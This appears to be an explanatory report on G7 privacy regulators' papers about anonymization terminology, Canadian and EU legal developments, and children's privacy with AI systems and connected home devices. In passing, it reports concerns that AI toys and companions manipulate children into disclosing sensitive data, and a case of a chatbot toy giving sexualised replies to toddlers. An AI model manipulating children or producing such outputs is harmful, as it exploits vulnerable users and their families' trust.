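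Translation adds to the confusion because the official French version of Ontario's law translates "de-identify" as "anonymiser", a term Quebec uses for a different and stricter category.

Quebec and Japan require anonymization to be "irreversible", but Quebec does not require an organisation to show "that zero risk exists", and Japan requires only that businesses be unable to restore the data by ordinary means. The regulators conclude that irreversibility is a legal standard and not necessarily an absolute state. The EU and UK GDPR do not use the word "irreversible", but they require organisations to consider the cost and time needed to identify someone and the available technology. Data that is anonymous today may therefore become personal again as attacks improve.

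A company that trains AI cannot rely on the label in a supplier's contract alone, because "de-identified" has different legal effects in different countries. The US health privacy rule may no longer apply to "de-identified" records bought from an American hospital, but a file with the same label in the UK is personal data, so the company needs a legal ground for training on it and a way to handle patients' requests. In Quebec, private companies need a "serious and legitimate" purpose even to use anonymized data.

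*Anonymity-washing* (Lestyán, Letrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning from the US FTC that hashing, which turns an identifier into a string of characters, does not make data anonymous, and that companies claiming otherwise may deceive consumers. The paper also discusses the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, under which a developer that trains on personal data cannot simply assume that the finished model is anonymous. The developer needs evidence about whether people could extract personal data from the model, including through prompts.

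The two G7 papers do not settle whether the synthetic prescriptions in the case study would be anonymous. Artificial data can still fail the legal tests for anonymity, which depend on whether someone can identify a real person.

### What has changed since 2024

The terminology paper's account of Canadian law is based partly on Bill C-27, a proposed federal law that failed when the parliamentary session ended in early 2025. The government introduced a replacement, Bill C-36, on 15 June 2026. According to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*, the new bill would require anonymization to leave "no reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances" of identifying someone. The law firm calls this a substantial shift from the absolute standard in C-27. However, the G7 regulators had already noted in 2024 that a parliamentary committee wanted to add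 the same phrase to C-27.

Bill C-36 would still protect de-identified data, but Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* explains that companies could use it for internal research and development without consent, subject to conditions. This could help AI developers. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes that a new body would also supervise private companies instead of the OPC. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that whether the bill would pass depended on the autumn session.

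The UK's ICO published its final anonymisation guidance in March 2025. The G7 regulators had cited only the 2021 draft, in which the ICO took the view that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

The EU's highest court took a similar approach on 4 September 2025, in a case between the EDPS and the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. As datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains, it replaced their names with random codes that only it could trace back, and then sent comments to an outside firm. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises three findings:

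- A person's opinions are information about that person.
- Pseudonymized data is not always personal data for the organisation that receives it.
- The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data.

The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

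The terminology paper's general statement that pseudonymized information is personal therefore needs a qualification. If the hospital sends its coded records to an AI company, they remain personal data for the hospital but may not be personal for the company if it has no reasonable way to identify the patients. With exact dates of birth and postcodes in the file, the company would struggle to show that it can't identify them. The hospital would also have to tell patients about the transfer, even if the data is anonymous for the company.

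The European Commission cited this ruling when it proposed a narrower definition of personal data in November 2025. EU member states rejected that change in their negotiating position of October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they also want to add wording on pseudonymization and allow some use of sensitive data for AI training, with safeguards. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the plans create "massive loopholes for AI". Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until it agrees its own position. If the final law keeps the current definition, companies will still have to apply the court's test case by case.

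## What has it asked of companies whose AI and devices reach children?

The working group's only other finished papers are on children's privacy. It drafted a statement on AI and children in 2024 and a paper on connected home devices in 2026, and the Roundtable adopted both. In them, the regulators ask companies to switch off tracking by default, collect little data, explain products in words a child can follow, and assess the risks to children. The texts are not binding, and companies must look to national law on harder questions, such as when a parent must consent.

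### The Statement on AI and Children

In the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on AI and Children* (2024), the regulators say that today's children will be the first to grow up in a world strongly influenced by AI. They consider children vulnerable because of their stage of development, their limited experience and their limited understanding of digital privacy. They describe three areas of concern:

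- **Decisions by AI:** A system may make an important decision about a child without giving the family enough information to challenge it. This can lead to discrimination.
- **Manipulation and deception:** Children may form bonds with AI toys or online companions, and then tell them sensitive things or let them influence their behaviour. People can also use a child's personal data to make deepfakes, including fake nude images.
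- **Training of AI models:** Developers may train models on children's data that they scrape from public sources or capture through connected devices.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada described the statement as covering "toys and educational software". The regulators discuss toys, but they don't list educational software as a risk. They mention education among the areas where AI has shown promise, and they recommend better digital literacy and training for school staff. Software that grades pupils could fall under their concern about decisions made with AI.

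Their recommendations are for several groups:

| For whom | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Developers and users of AI systems | Design for privacy from the start |
| | Reduce the risks of addiction, manipulation and discrimination |
| | Protect children from commercial exploitation, including profiling for commercial purposes |
| | Limit the use of children's data in training and the model's inappropriate outputs, and document these limits |
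| | Assess privacy risks in writing, and consider separate AI tools for children |
| | Be transparent, and use models whose results people can trace and explain |
| Bodies that write national and international standards | Take account of risks to children in the design, deployment and marketing of AI |
| Policymakers | Promote digital literacy, including among staff who use AI in education |
| The DPAs themselves | Lead in identifying risks to children, enforce the law and raise awareness |

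The regulators name only developers, users and themselves. The other two groups are inferred from what the recommendations would require. "Users" probably means organisations, such as a school that buys a tutoring system, since children could hardly carry out these measures.

Most of the measures are aims, and the regulators give no test for whether a company has met them. For example, they do not explain how a developer would recognise that a toy is addictive. The documented limits on training data and outputs are easier to check, because an inspector can ask to see the document. Explainability is harder to achieve, because developers often cannot trace why a large language model gave a particular answer.

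Limits on outputs matter for toys already on the market. Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that a plush toy for toddlers gave sexualised responses to questions. It was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

### The 2025 statement on innovation

The heads of the G7 data protection and privacy authorities adopted *Promoting Responsible Innovation and Protecting Children by Prioritizing Privacy* (2025) in the Roundtable's name. They argued mainly that people are more willing to use new products they trust, so privacy can help companies grow. They gave no figures to support this.

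The regulators warned about deceptive design that leads children to make poor privacy decisions. They also noted that every G7 jurisdiction requires parental consent for at least some uses of children's data. Their most ambitious request was for companies to design for privacy "even when they are not legally required" to do so.

### How connected devices track a household

The G7 regulators' *Joint Paper on Connected Home Devices and Children's Privacy* (2026) discusses products such as smart TVs, voice assistants and internet-connected toys. It lists several tracking technologies but does not explain how they work.

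Lewis Silkin's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance for consumer IoT products* (2025) describes automatic content recognition, in which a smart TV periodically captures what is on the screen and matches it against a library of content. The company uses the result to choose advertisements. If a TV shows cartoons every weekday afternoon, the company could guess that a child lives there.

Another is device fingerprinting, in which a company combines details such as a device's model, software version, language and settings into a pattern unusual enough to recognise the device later. People cannot delete a fingerprint the way they can delete a cookie, which is a small file on the device.

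The regulators say particular care is needed because people expect the most privacy at home, where a device can monitor other residents and visitors as well as its owner, and because children may be less aware of the consequences of how their data is used. For example, a microphone in a child's bedroom could pick up family arguments, signs of illness and the voices of friends who didn't choose the device.

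The principles apply to devices that target children, process their information or are likely to reach them. This is broader than an example the heads gave the year before, in which they suggested limiting the tracking of users "known to be children". A TV manufacturer could avoid finding out who watches, but it would struggle to deny that children are likely to use a family television.

The ten principles fall into three groups:

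| Subject | Principles, with their numbers | What companies should do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data | Privacy by design and default (1), retention (7) | Switch off location tracking and behavioural advertising by default. Set profiling, account creation and data sharing to off or to the most private option. Delete data when it is no longer necessary. |
| Information and choice | Transparency (2), consent (3), control (4), passive collection (6) | Explain data use in short, clear pieces suited to the child's maturity, and inform parents. Avoid deceptive design. Offer visible choices that people can change later, and give notice when a device collects data. |
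| The company's own duties | Lawful and fair use (5), security (8), supply chain (9), best interests of the child (10) | Assess risks specific to children and have a legal ground for using their data. Update software automatically, take responsibility when sharing data with suppliers, and consider how children will use the device. |

### A talking toy without a screen

Suppose a company sells a teddy bear with a microphone. The bear sends what a child says to the company's servers, an outside AI company generates the reply, and parents set the bear up with a phone app. The ICO's *Connected toys and devices*, part of its code for online services that children are likely to use, has a similar example and is more detailed than the G7 paper on several points.

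The G7 regulators are clearest on default settings. The manufacturer must sell the bear with location tracking and behavioural advertising turned off, and with data sharing off or as private as possible, rather than rely on parents to change the settings. It is less clear whether the AI company may train its models on the recordings. The regulators warned in 2024 about training on data from connected devices, but their 2026 paper does not mention AI. It also sets no limits on what the bear may say to a child, so the earlier statement is more useful on that point.

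The bear has to give conspicuous notice while it collects data. Without a screen, it could use a light or a spoken message. This principle is titled "Avoid the Passive Collection of Data", but its text requires only notice. A bear that recorded all day with its light on could comply, although it would conflict with the separate principle of collecting as little data as possible.

The principle also does not specify what a toy bear may do while it listens for its name. The ICO wants the toy to show when it is listening in this way and to collect no personal data until it hears its name. It also wants listening to be easy to switch off, so that the child can still play with the toy offline as far as practicable.

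The regulators defer to national law on parental consent. They ask for consent that suits the child's maturity or, "where appropriate or legally required", for a parent's consent. They do not set an age or explain how the manufacturer should check that the adult using the app is the child's parent. A company that sells the bear in several countries has to settle both questions in each country.

A visiting friend is even harder to protect, because the parent who set up the bear cannot normally consent for someone else's child. The regulators recognise that devices can monitor visitors, but none of their principles explains how to protect them. The ICO advises companies to make the default version suitable for all children and offer separate profiles for regular users. But it admits that getting consent from people without an account "may be difficult", as Lewis Silkin's *ICO guidance on the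 Internet of Things* (2026) points out.

The regulators do not set a retention period either. The manufacturer may keep recordings for as long as their purpose requires. A manufacturer that needs a recording only to produce a reply should delete it soon afterwards, but one that also wants to improve its AI has a reason to keep it longer. UK law also has no fixed limit, according to the 2025 draft of the ICO's *How long should we keep personal information for?*. The draft gives the example of a smart speaker company that trains AI on users' questions, deletes them when an account closes and lets people choose to delete recordings weekly, monthly or yearly.

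The manufacturer must also take responsibility when it shares data with the AI company, even if it cannot fully control that company's security. The regulators do not say what the contract should contain or who should answer a parent's request to delete a recording. In the UK, this depends on what each company does. Under the 2025 draft of the ICO's *How do we ensure accountability in IoT products?*, a supplier that only follows the manufacturer's instructions has a more limited role, but one that also uses the data for its own purposes needs its own legal ground.

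### Age checks and deepfakes

In Paris, the heads addressed two more risks to children in two texts that are not working group papers. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement for Privacy-Preserving Age Assurance* covers methods for checking or estimating a user's age. The heads want services to use these methods only in specific contexts, such as where the law sets a minimum age or less intrusive measures would not work as well. Companies should collect only the data they need for the check, protect it, and not reuse the result or track people with it. The checks should also be accurate and respect rights such as access to information.

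The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities noted in their communiqué that AI tools make it easy to create intimate deepfakes of children. They said some authorities had taken enforcement action, reminded developers to prevent such images, or encouraged parents to share fewer photos of their children on social networks, but made no joint recommendation.

### Do the principles go beyond existing rules?

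In the UK, the ten principles for connected devices add very little. The ICO published its final guidance on smart devices on 11 June 2026, two weeks before the G7 paper. Under that guidance, companies should already switch off targeted advertising by default if children are likely to use a product. *Connected products* (James and Gascoigne, 2026) concludes that the guidance explains existing law and adds no new requirements.

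The British guidance is also stricter or more specific in several places. The G7 regulators stress "appropriate assessments", while Lewis Silkin notes that under the ICO's guidance most companies will need a formal impact assessment, which must cover children's rights if children might use the product. The ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026) lists encryption and multifactor authentication under security, but the G7 principles mention neither. The ICO's guidance also covers what companies infer about people, such as a guess about someone's health.

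The ICO received 13 responses to its draft, according to its *Consultation on draft guidance on consumer Internet of Things products and services*. Some respondents said the draft did not sufficiently cover generative AI, manipulative requests for consent from children, or outside services built into devices. The ICO added material on generative AI and outside services, but on manipulative consent it mostly referred companies to its existing rules.

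The ICO led the G7 paper, which probably grew out of the regulator's own work. The ICO's code for children's services already had a section called "Avoid passive collection of personal data". The only practical tool the G7 regulators cite is the *Sample data protection impact assessment* for a connected toy, which the ICO prepared with a toy manufacturer.

The principles may be more useful elsewhere. Lewis Silkin notes that the EU has several laws on connected products but no single practical guide like the ICO's, and that the closest predecessor dates from 2014. The G7 paper is newer, though much less detailed. In their age assurance statement, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities say that privacy by design "may be required" in some jurisdictions, which implies that others do not require it. A manufacturer that follows the principles in those other jurisdictions could do more than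 the law requires. But even under the principle on the child's best interests, the regulators refer companies to each country's binding rules.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) has since published similar advice in its *Children’s privacy code*, released on 20 October 2026. It asks services to start with their most private settings and keep location data off by default, and it encourages impact assessments, especially for riskier products. The code interprets Canada's existing privacy law, so the OPC could have reached these positions without the G7 paper.

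Manufacturers and child-rights groups do not appear to have responded publicly to the G7 paper, and no regulator is known to have used its principles. Law firms have summarized the paper for their clients, as A&O Shearman and DWW's *Privacy Commissioner strengthens international cooperation* did, but these summaries do not assess whether it will change anything.

In the ICO's *Think your smart toaster is just making toast* (2026), Andrew Laughlin of the consumer group Which? welcomed the regulator's guidance but warned that "guidance on its own isn't enough". The ICO plans to check this year whether makers of connected TVs, which are in 70% of British households, comply with UK law and give people a meaningful choice over their data.
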